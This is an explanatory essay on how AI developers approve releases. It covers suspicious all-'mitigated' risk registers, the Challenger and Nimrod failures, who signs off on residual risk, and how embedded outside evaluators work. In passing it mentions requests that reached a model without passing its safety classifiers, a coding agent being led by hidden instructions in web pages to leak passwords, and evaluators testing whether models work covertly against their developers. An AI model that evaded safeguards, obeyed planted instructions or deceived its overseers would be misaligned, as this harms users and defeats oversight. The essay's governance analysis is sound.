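| Count the classifiers' alerts | No. The setting also turned off the logging |
| Send a harmless test request along every route on a list that staff wrote from memory | Probably not. Staff had not considered these platforms as a source of risk |
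| Send the same request along every route that appears in the model's traffic records | Yes, if the request should have triggered a block |
| Compare the exchanges that reach the model with those that the classifiers examine and can block | Yes, probably within a day |

A safeguard needs proof of deployment on every route before it can be called "in place". The classifiers lacked that proof, so their February entry should have listed the human feedback platforms as uncovered, however well the classifiers performed elsewhere.

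A second incident on the same platforms shows why developers need to keep comparing traffic after launch. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about unauthorised use of its models, and the company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained access beyond their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model itself or reached customers' data.

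Even a carefully prepared list of approved routes would not have included this one. Engineers can still detect requests that bypass the classifiers without approval if they count all requests at the model, subtract those with approved exemptions, and investigate whenever the remainder exceeds the number that the classifiers examined.

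## Why is a list marked entirely as mitigated a warning sign?

A register that marks every risk as "mitigated" is suspicious because an honest team seldom finishes everything by the day of the review, whereas a team that marks risks as mitigated out of habit or under pressure produces such a list every time. The rarer these lists are among honest teams, the more an approver should worry. The list is evidence about how the team made it, but it doesn't prove that the model is unsafe. A harmless model can have a register that nobody checked, and every entry can be accurate while the remaining risk is still too high to accept.

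### How likely is it that a clean list is honest?

Suppose 1,000 teams each bring a register of 20 risks to a release review. Of these, 900 are honest and mark a risk as mitigated only if someone has verified the safeguard. By the day of the review, each safeguard has an 80% chance of having passed its test, independently of the others. The remaining 100 teams tick every box regardless. The chance that an honest team has a clean list is:

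0.8²⁰ = 0.012, or about 1.2%

About 10 of the honest teams therefore bring a clean list, as do all 100 box-ticking teams. The chance that a clean list comes from a box-ticking team is:

100 ÷ (100 + 10) = 91%

Now suppose each safeguard has a 98% chance of having passed. About 67% of honest teams, or 601 of them, then bring a clean list:

100 ÷ (100 + 601) = 14%

The lists look identical in the two cases, and in both, one team in ten marks every risk as mitigated whether or not it is. But honest teams can rarely mark every risk as mitigated in the first case, and usually can in the second. An approver therefore needs to check the company's earlier registers to see how often safeguards had passed by this stage.

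The result also depends on the number of risks and on whether they are independent:

| Risks in the register | Honest teams with a clean list | Chance that a clean list comes from a box-ticking team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent risks, 80% chance each | 1.2% | 91% |
| 20 independent risks, 90% chance each | 12% | 48% |
| 20 independent risks, 98% chance each | 67% | 14% |
| 6 independent risks, 80% chance each | 26% | 30% |
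| 20 risks in four groups of five, 80% chance for each group | 41% | 21% |
| 20 risks that all pass or fail together, 80% chance | 80% | 12% |

In the last two rows, the risks depend on each other. If one filter protects against five risks and works for either all of them or none, those five entries together have only one chance to fail. Honest teams then produce clean lists more often, so a clean list is weaker evidence of box-ticking.

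Differences between teams have a similar effect. Suppose half of the honest teams hold their reviews late, when 98% of safeguards have passed, and half hold them early, when only 62% have. The average is still 80%, but a third of honest teams now have a clean list, and the chance that such a list comes from a box-ticking team falls to 25%. The 91% figure is therefore close to a worst case, because real risks are seldom as independent, or real teams as uniform, as the calculation assumes.

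Even readers who knew for certain that a box-ticking team wrote the list would learn little about the model from it. If 80% of that team's safeguards work, an average of four of the 20 entries are wrongly marked as mitigated. All four might concern minor problems such as badly formatted reports, or one might concern biological weapons.

An honest team can also be wrong. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates "error", a manager's honest misjudgement of a project's status, from "bias", the tendency to make the status look better than the manager believes it is. Suppose the honest teams' tests are so weak that they pass half of the safeguards that don't work, so these teams now mark 90% of their risks as mitigated. The chance that a clean list comes from a box-ticking team falls to 48%, which gives the approver more reason to trust the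 team. But the list itself is less reliable, because the chance that all 20 of its safeguards work also falls, from about 10% to 5.5%.

### Closing a problem without fixing it

Some companies won't hold a launch meeting while any risk is open, or make the owner of each open risk explain it at every meeting. An owner can satisfy either rule in a minute by marking the risk as mitigated, while fixing the problem may take months.

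One example is NASA's tracking of a fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described in its 1986 report. Two rubber O-rings sealed each booster joint against hot gas, the second as a backup to the first. In June 1985, engineers took apart a joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed and that the gas had eroded the second as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a "launch constraint", which under Marshall's rules required staff to resolve the problem before the next launch or have sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur.

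Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight, but the problem stayed on the list for discussion before each launch. In December, during a monthly call, Marshall asked Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including tests Thiokol had not yet run. When Thiokol forwarded the closure request to NASA, it acknowledged that a full solution would take some time.

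Russell told the commission that a problem normally closed only after engineers had put a correction in place and verified it. Asked why he had proposed closing this one while his team was still looking for a correction, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that the request came from Marshall's director of engineering, who took the problem seriously and had written three months earlier that the O-rings needed priority attention.

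On 23 January 1986, staff made an entry about the space shuttle's booster joints in the tracking system: "problem is considered closed". Challenger launched five days later, and one of those joints failed, killing all seven people aboard.

Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request and that the staff who ran the system had recorded the closure by mistake. The quality representative who normally reminded managers of open problems at the readiness reviews did not mention this one. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed the final review panel, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived the constraint.

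The episode is strong evidence that a problem's status can change while the hardware stays the same, but much weaker evidence that the closure caused the accident. The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed was between two segments of the booster, though Thiokol had asked NASA to close the O-ring problems in both kinds of joint. The open constraint also hadn't stopped any earlier flight. The commission counted six waivers in a row, so an accurate entry might only have led to another waiver.

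### What a clean list can leave out

A team can also produce a fully mitigated list by removing the risks it can't mitigate. If it has identified 25 risks and has no safeguard for five of them, it can move those five to a list of "research questions" and present the other 20, perhaps accurately, as mitigated. Sometimes a risk is missing because nobody thought of it, as with the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February assessment.

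A NASA rule removed risks in this way, though no one intended to hide them. Staff followed up only anomalies outside the range of previous experience. Each flight with a damaged O-ring widened that range, so the next damaged ring could count as normal. The commission concluded that this practice allowed major problems to disappear from the reporting system. An AI company could make the same mistake if it recorded a new model's failures only when they were worse than the previous model's.

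Vague entries are also easier to close than precise ones. If the coding agent's team has a single entry for "hidden instructions", it can mark the whole entry as mitigated after testing the filter only on English web pages.

A precise analysis can shrink to a single reassuring word as it moves up an organisation. After a cold launch in January 1985, Mulloy presented an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage to managers at Marshall. He warned that low temperatures made it more likely that hot gas would get past the first ring, and that the next flight could have the same problem. By the top-level review in February, the analysis had become a one-page chart that described the risk as "acceptable", partly because the joint had a backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting that ring as a reliable backup more than two years earlier. The chart didn't mention temperature. The O-rings were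 at 53°F for the January 1985 launch and at 31°F for Challenger's.

The label "mitigated" can hide residual risk. A risk may be marked "mitigated" whether its filter stops 90% of attacks or 99.9%, although the first filter lets through 100 times as many.

The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows how people can overlook open risks even when the list records them. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (UK government, 2009), described the accident in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

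The aircraft already had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review found, in a summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" in the finished safety case. So at most 30% of the hazards were settled in a document meant to show that the aircraft was safe. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its part of the work.

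The Nimrod list wasn't marked entirely as mitigated, but it is evidence about what produces lists that are. The review found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this assumption had reduced the safety case to a "tickbox" exercise. People who already believe that a product is safe have little reason to read the entries. If the list had used one label for every hazard, later readers could not have found the 70% that nobody had settled.

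### People who grade their own work

The engineer who built a safeguard usually knows the most about it, so a company may ask that engineer to report its status. But an unfavorable report then reflects badly on the engineer who writes it.

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from ordinary software projects. In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that 60% of their reports to senior management were biased. The bias was more than twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse, so more than 40% of all the reports were too optimistic. Keil and three other researchers later summarised the results in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*.

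These figures are about progress on software projects, where the usual bad news is a delay or a missing feature. We can't use them as the share of box-ticking teams in the calculation above, because a manager can exaggerate progress without marking every item as complete. Engineers might also be more candid about a danger to life than about a missed deadline. Still, the study shows that slanted reports were common among experienced professionals, so an approver shouldn't assume that only a dishonest few would write them.

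In a later experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review, employees were less likely to report a possible problem if they believed they were responsible for it, or if they believed there was enough time to correct it. Both conditions often apply to an engineer whose filter fails a test two weeks before launch. She built the filter and expects to fix it within days, so she may mark the risk as mitigated before she has fixed it. If the repair isn't finished by launch, the entry will be false even though she never meant to deceive anyone.

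A project's importance adds to the pressure. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who worked on computer systems for government agencies, found that respondents were more likely to slant their reports in large, important projects and in projects that lacked controls. In another study, project managers were less willing to report the truth about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed. The launch of a company's most capable model is likely to be a large, important project with the chief executive's support. A survey can't show that these conditions caused the bias, but they are a good reason to have someone other than the builder set the status.

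Senior managers can also ignore accurate reports. Before the US government launched HealthCare.gov, its health insurance website, in October 2013, outside consultants warned of many of the problems that later crippled it. Some White House officials heard the warning in April, yet lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. When staff see that a warning like this made no difference, they have less reason to give another.

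### A good reason for a clean list

Sometimes a careful company should have a clean list, because it may refuse to schedule the release meeting until every blocking risk has passed its test. If a tester found a fault and recorded it in the register in March, the engineers would have fixed it before the approver saw the list in May.

This reply is right about the probability. If every honest team waits until its list is clean, all 900 honest teams submit clean lists, and so do the 100 box-ticking teams. The chance that a clean list comes from a box-ticking team is then 10%, the same as before the approver saw the list.

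But a rule about blocking risks doesn't explain a register in which every risk is mitigated. The company doesn't need to fix trivial faults before launch, so a few should remain open. Serious risks that no longer block release should also differ in how much risk remains. In the coding agent's register, for example, a successful deletion test would remove the only block. The agent would still leak some passwords each month, and the company would still have no safeguard for cooperating agents beyond keeping the feature off.

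The rule also gives teams a stronger incentive to close entries early and treat mitigation as a formality. Lists with every entry marked as mitigated become normal, so the approver learns less from the final list and has to look at how the team arrived at it.

If approvers treated every clean list as suspect, teams would soon learn to leave one harmless risk open to look honest. Suspicion can also make reporting worse. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014) describes projects in which teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive. An approver can reduce this danger by asking every team the same questions, whether or not its list is clean.

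### Five questions for the approver

**What residual risk remains?** The team should be able to give a range for each serious risk and explain where the range came from. "None" is a reasonable answer only if the company has removed whatever made the harm possible. Asking this would have immediately exposed how weak the case was for closing the O-ring problem, because Thiokol had admitted in writing that it hadn't fully solved it.

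Readers can ask what failed a test, because an honest team should usually have a failure to show even if it waited to fix everything on the list. If each of 20 safeguards has an independent 80% chance of passing its first test, about four should fail at first, and there is only a 1.2% chance that none does.

Suppose that 90% of honest teams can produce a record of a failed test, compared with 20% of box-ticking teams. If a clean list has a 14% chance of coming from a box-ticking team, such a record lowers that chance to about 4%, and the lack of one raises it to about 57%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a test history can be more informative than the list.

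The approver should ask for the complete history, because a selection can hide a pattern. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only for earlier flights with O-ring damage and saw nothing unusual. The commission included the flights without damage and found that all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. An approver who sees only a safeguard's successful tests could miss a similar pattern, such as a filter failing mainly on long documents.

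The approver can find risks the team has dropped by comparing the register with its earlier versions and with the previous model's register. The team should be able to say who removed each one and why. Removing the feature that created the risk is a good reason, and an engineer can check it. But if the team dropped a risk because it couldn't test for it, the risk belongs back on the list. The approver should also look for entries that have been merged or renamed, since a broader entry can hide a serious risk.

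Safeguards lapse, so a team that keeps testing will sometimes have to reopen a risk it had marked as mitigated. If a product has gone through several versions and nobody has ever reopened a risk, the team may have stopped checking the closed ones. NASA, for example, stopped actively reviewing problems once they were closed. The absence of reopened risks means much less for a product's first release, when safeguards may have had little time to lapse.

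A register that lists only one status for each risk doesn't show whether any engineers think that status is wrong. Marshall's engineers had objected in writing to the design of the booster joint as early as 1977, and the commission found no reply to two memos that followed in 1978 and 1979. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president that a failure could cost lives. Someone who read only that the problem was closed would not have learned of either objection.

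The approver should ask the testers this question directly, because their managers may not know the answer or may not want to pass it on. MIT Sloan Management Review advises executives to seek views from several levels of an organisation. Robert Ebeling, who managed the ignition system for Thiokol's rocket motors, had told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the O-rings. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

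## Who may accept the remaining risk, and who checks them?

A warning like Ebeling's can stop a launch only if it reaches someone with the authority to refuse. A company therefore has to decide in advance who may accept the remaining risk, and who will check that person's information before they sign off.

### Four roles

The risk owner manages a risk from day to day. The *assessor* estimates the residual risk, the *reviewer* tries to show that the estimate is wrong, and the approver accepts the risk that remains.

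The head of agent security owns the risk that the coding agent will leak passwords, and the assessors are the testers who estimated 2 to 10 leaks a month. Suppose a reviewer from another department questions their assumption that only one browsing task in a thousand leads to a hostile page. The testers took that figure from a survey of ordinary websites, but customers mostly send the agent to programming forums, where any stranger can post. The reviewer thinks one task in 200 is more realistic, which would mean 10 to 50 leaks a month. The chief product officer then considers both estimates when deciding whether to accept the risk.

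If the same person does two of these jobs, the company loses a check. An assessor who reviews her own estimate will repeat the assumptions she didn't notice making, such as the choice of websites. The reviewer shouldn't make the final decision either, because she would then have to defend her own launches, and someone else would have to challenge her.

A startup with twelve employees can't find four people for every risk. It could have engineers from different teams assess each other's work and pay an outsider to review only the risks that could kill someone. Each risk's owner and approver should still be different people.

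### What makes an approval accountable

Suppose nine executives approve the agent's launch by raising no objection in a meeting. After an accident, each can say they relied on the other eight. Somebody has to be answerable by name, so a committee can advise on the decision, but it can make the decision only if the minutes record how each member voted.

Whoever accepts the remaining risk needs authority that matches the possible harm. A product manager can reasonably accept a few badly formatted reports but not a small chance of a pandemic, and she probably couldn't delay a launch that the chief executive had already announced. Sending every risk to the chief executive doesn't work either, because he would soon sign without reading. If he had 300 entries a month, spending ten minutes on each would take him 50 hours.

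The approver also needs to see the residual risk and any disagreement about it, preferably in the words of the person who disagrees. Her record could then answer the objection:

> I have read the reviewer's objection of 28 August, with its estimate of 10 to 50 leaks a month. I think this is too high for the businesses we have checked, but I can't rule it out. I accept the risk with the limit at 10 leaks a month, and I have asked for a weekly count until 1 October. Signed, the chief product officer, 1 September.

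She might be wrong about the businesses, but anyone who investigates later will know that she saw the higher figure and why she discounted it. The date shows that she signed before the launch, whereas an approval signed a week afterwards would only record what the company had already done.

None of this helps if the approver can't realistically say no. If the company has already announced a launch date, sold subscriptions and tied her bonus to the launch, her approval is close to a formality. The company can make refusal easier by waiting for her decision before announcing a date and by not tying her pay to launch dates.

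### Higher risks need more senior signatures

In the US military, who may accept a risk depends on its size. Under MIL-STD-882E, staff first rate each hazard High, Serious, Medium or Low. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, they must use the standard's own definitions when deciding whether to accept the risk, unless officials have formally approved alternatives, so a team can't redefine "catastrophic" on its own to avoid a difficult conversation.

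The rating then determines who may sign. The standard leaves this to a separate document, Department of Defense Instruction 5000.02, as AcqNotes explains. The instruction's 2013 version assigned the levels as follows:

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must a representative of the users agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | The program manager, who runs the project | No |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees several projects | Yes |
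| High | The component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Army | Yes |

Third, the user representative, who speaks for the people who will operate the equipment, has to agree. The program manager is responsible for the project's cost and schedule, but the representative's colleagues may be on board when something fails. The official can then accept the risk, before anyone is exposed to it.

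Each acceptance covers one configuration of the equipment, used in a stated way in a stated environment. The same hazard may be more dangerous when engineers fly an early prototype with unfinished software, and may then need a separate acceptance. If accident reports later show that a risk is Serious rather than Medium, the program manager can no longer accept it.

An AI company could copy most of this with little effort. The coding agent's register already follows this approach on a small scale, with the chief executive signing for biological weapons and the chief product officer for the rest. But the rating determines who decides, so a manager who rates a hazard Medium keeps the decision for himself. He could also accept forty Medium risks one at a time without any senior official considering their combined risk.

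### One official for a whole system

US federal agencies deal with the total by having one *authorising official* accept the risk of an entire computer system. The procedure comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-37*, a commercial summary, lists five tasks in this order:

1. Staff assemble a package of evidence about the system.
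2. The official determines how large the risk is, with advice from the people who oversee risk across the agency.
3. She chooses a response, such as accepting the risk, reducing it or avoiding it.
4. She authorises the system, with any conditions, or refuses.
5. She reports the decision to senior leaders, risk owners and others with a stake in the system.

The permission is called an authorisation to operate. It states the terms on which the system may run and usually an end date, unless the agency monitors the system well enough to keep the authorisation under continuous review. The official can ask a deputy to do the preparation, but she must make and sign the decision herself. Agencies may do some of the earlier work in a different order. The last step before a system goes into operation is still her explicit acceptance of the risk, according to OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Chapter 3*,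 which reproduces a draft of an earlier edition.

In the NIST wording reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, the official accepts risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and "the Nation". NIST treats this as an inherently federal responsibility, so the official must be a federal employee. A contractor may build and run the system but can't accept the risk on the public's behalf.

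The official isn't neutral, though. NIST expects her to oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work it supports, so she probably wants it running. But she holds a public office, and her superiors can remove her from it.

A release decision can use both precedents. Each entry goes to an approver senior enough for its severity, and then someone accepts the product as a whole. For version 2.0 of the coding agent, the chief product officer can lift the block on deleted data. The chief executive still has to agree to the release, because it also exposes the public to the biological risk.

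### How four AI companies approve a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of it afterwards. However, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

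The exception is well chosen, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument plays a "major role". Executives wanting to avoid two more approvals could write a report that relied on the argument a little less. The two bodies also approve only the report, which may cover many models, and not each later launch.

Anthropic's staff can dissent in two ways. Their comments on a draft Risk Report go to the executives and later to the board and the trust. They can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. An engineer who thinks the executives followed every rule but still accepted too much risk can't use this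 second route, because she has no breach to report. She can still say so in public, since Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. By design, the review does not assess whether the decisions were good.

OpenAI sets out its approval rules in the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that, before deployment, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own staff, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates,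 has the authority to accept the residual risk and may follow or reject the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee would be able to halt a release. On paper, this is a stronger power than Anthropic's board ordinarily has.

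OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote mainly to meet Californian and European law, bars deployment of a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk. Staff must also write down why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that judgment. But the document doesn't name the approver. It states only that a model within the limits "may be approved", and refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance.

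OpenAI's post of 18 November is even looser. OpenAI says only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it's unclear whether a model could be released to the public without the group ever discussing it.

A new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may settle the matter. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a version that would codify its newer practices, and it does not appear to have published one by late November. The published approval rules therefore predate Astra, the model that prompted OpenAI to tighten its safeguards.

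Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's policies of February 2025 give less detail. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the assessment of a model with a recommendation and make the final decision. Because the officers can delegate, an outsider can't tell how senior the person who signed was. Google DeepMind requires an appropriate "corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before it makes a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available. The policy names several internal councils that might do this, but it doesn't specify which must approve a given release.

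### How the written policies score

The research group SaferAI looked for these arrangements in twelve companies' published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. They mainly test whether a policy specifies who does what and who checks how they do it.

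| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall score | Median 18%; highest 34% (Anthropic), lowest 8% (Cohere) |
| Risk governance | Median 20% |
| Best governance practice found at any company, combined | 75% |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0%; Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each |
| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% |

SaferAI also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. On governance, the typical company scored 55 percentage points lower than it would have by copying its peers' best practices, a wider gap than for any other part of risk management. Naming an approver requires no new research. SaferAI suggests that other industries already offer precedents for governance, while some methods of risk analysis for frontier AI are still in development.

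The scores measure what companies had written down, so a company that scored zero may still have a risk officer, and a company could score well with an officer who approves everything. The study also dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI promised to rewrite its own.

### Executives gain from the launch and the public bears the risk

All four approval chains run through people who work for the company. Suppose a launch will earn a company $100 million but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $30 billion of damage. The company could pay at most $5 billion before it went bankrupt, so its own expected result is:

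$100 million − 0.01 × $5 billion = a gain of $50 million

Counting the whole of the damage gives a different answer:

$100 million − 0.01 × $30 billion = a loss of $200 million

An honest executive with perfect information could therefore approve a launch that leaves everyone else worse off. The launch would be justified if the benefits to customers are worth more than $200 million, but the company would calculate a net gain for itself either way.

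The military asks a representative of the people exposed to a serious risk to agree beforehand, but nobody has that role when an AI company accepts a risk to the public. This is the main reason to doubt that a company should approve its own residual risk. In a related accusation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control.

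There are good reasons to involve the executives in the decision, but they don't explain why an executive's judgment should be final. The executives bear part of the risk, since a pandemic would endanger them too and a scandal could end their careers. They also know the model better than most outsiders, and a regulator with less knowledge could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Anthropic accepts much of the argument against giving executives the final say. It says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

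The most obvious answer is to require the board's approval. A board can stop a launch that the chief executive wants, which no outside evaluator can do. But directors depend on managers for most of their information, and an ordinary board serves the same company whose gains and losses produced the first sum above. Trustees without shares and directors of a nonprofit have less reason to favour a launch, although the OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI and benefits when the company does well.

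### Evaluators inside the company

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors since October 2026. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

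METR is a reviewer and cannot refuse a release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says that the safety of the models remains Anthropic's responsibility. But embedded evaluators can follow how the company makes its decisions and talk to the staff involved. An executive tempted to sign a weak estimate knows that people with access to much of the same evidence may publish their disagreement. That could prevent some bad approvals, but not a launch that the executives were willing to defend in public or one that went ahead before the evaluators finished writing.

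Timing is already a problem in Anthropic's formal procedure for outside review of Risk Reports. The company sends a report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. If the executives approved a report on 1 March and sent it to the board and the trust the next day, the reviewers might receive it on 9 March and publish on 8 April, more than five weeks after the approval. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report. The executives would still approve the report before the review, unless the company changed that step too.

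Access also varies by evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, which covers the eleven-month gap in the filters. If Anthropic withheld approval, the public might never learn what the reviewers thought. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

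Anthropic chooses its evaluators and pays at least one of them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture for embedded evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. A firm that hopes for years of such work has a reason to be lenient. For formal reviews of Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. Accenture has many other clients, so it could afford to lose Anthropic, but the team doing the work may still not feel free to risk that.

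Evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies are reasonably worried about trade secrets, but the details a competitor would most want are sometimes the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

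On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

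Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees say. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. An engineer who thinks her managers ignored a warning may not want the company to know she is talking to an evaluator.

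Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. thezvi argues that the new terms fall short of this, though he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

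Whether the narrower access is enough depends on the question. If Apollo wants to find out whether training encouraged a model to deceive people, it probably needs the training data and earlier versions of the model more than it needs Slack. But Slack messages would be some of the best evidence of whether an executive saw a serious objection before he approved a launch.

### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

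OpenAI says its assessors also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic also signed it, and describes the commitment in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

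The accord makes it embarrassing for a signatory to have no outside review at all. But it is voluntary, so a signatory can still decide how much access its auditor gets. Altman's September pledge and OpenAI's November agreements show how much that access can vary. Both provide for outside evaluators, but an evaluator with employee-like access could read messages that Apollo can't. The accord also doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed it.

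A legal duty, such as the one in Illinois's audit law, is stronger because a company can't drop it when an audit becomes inconvenient. Audits are good for checking whether a company followed its own procedure, including whether the named approver signed before the launch and whether anyone removed an objection from her papers. They are less useful for judging whether she accepted too much risk, especially if the company never set a limit. An auditor who comes once a year will also find most mistakes after the model is in use. To stop a launch, a law would have to forbid release until the auditor had reported, or let an official act on a bad report, as the European Commission can when it orders a company to withdraw a model.

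## What do release conditions and refusals to release look like in practice?

An approver who isn't ready to say yes can allow a smaller release, or one that ends if something goes wrong, instead of canceling the launch. She has to write the conditions precisely enough that everyone can tell when the company has broken one.

Suppose the coding agent has passed its tests and the company wants to open it to the public. The chief product officer is worried about fraud, so she writes in her decision, "We will monitor fraud closely after launch." The company could keep that promise while criminals built a thousand fake banking sites, provided somebody was watching them do it. A stronger condition would read:

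> Every Monday, an analyst from outside the product team counts the fake banking sites that customers built with the agent in the previous week. If there are more than three, or if there is no count by noon, the operations team has until 6 p.m. that day to block new accounts from publishing websites. The block stays in place until the chief product officer signs a new decision.

The condition now has a measure (the number of sites), a limit (three a week), a deadline, a person who checks, and a consequence. Without the limit, staff would debate whether eight sites were a lot for a product with a million users. They might also agree to switch publishing off but, without a deadline, take two weeks to do it. The clause about a missing count is needed because a broken counting tool would otherwise look like a week without fraud.

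The company should decide on the consequence before launch, because afterwards it will be earning money from the feature and customers will depend on it. A modest consequence is also more likely to be carried out. A manager will stop new accounts from publishing much more readily than she will withdraw the whole agent, so the company can reserve withdrawal for a higher count.

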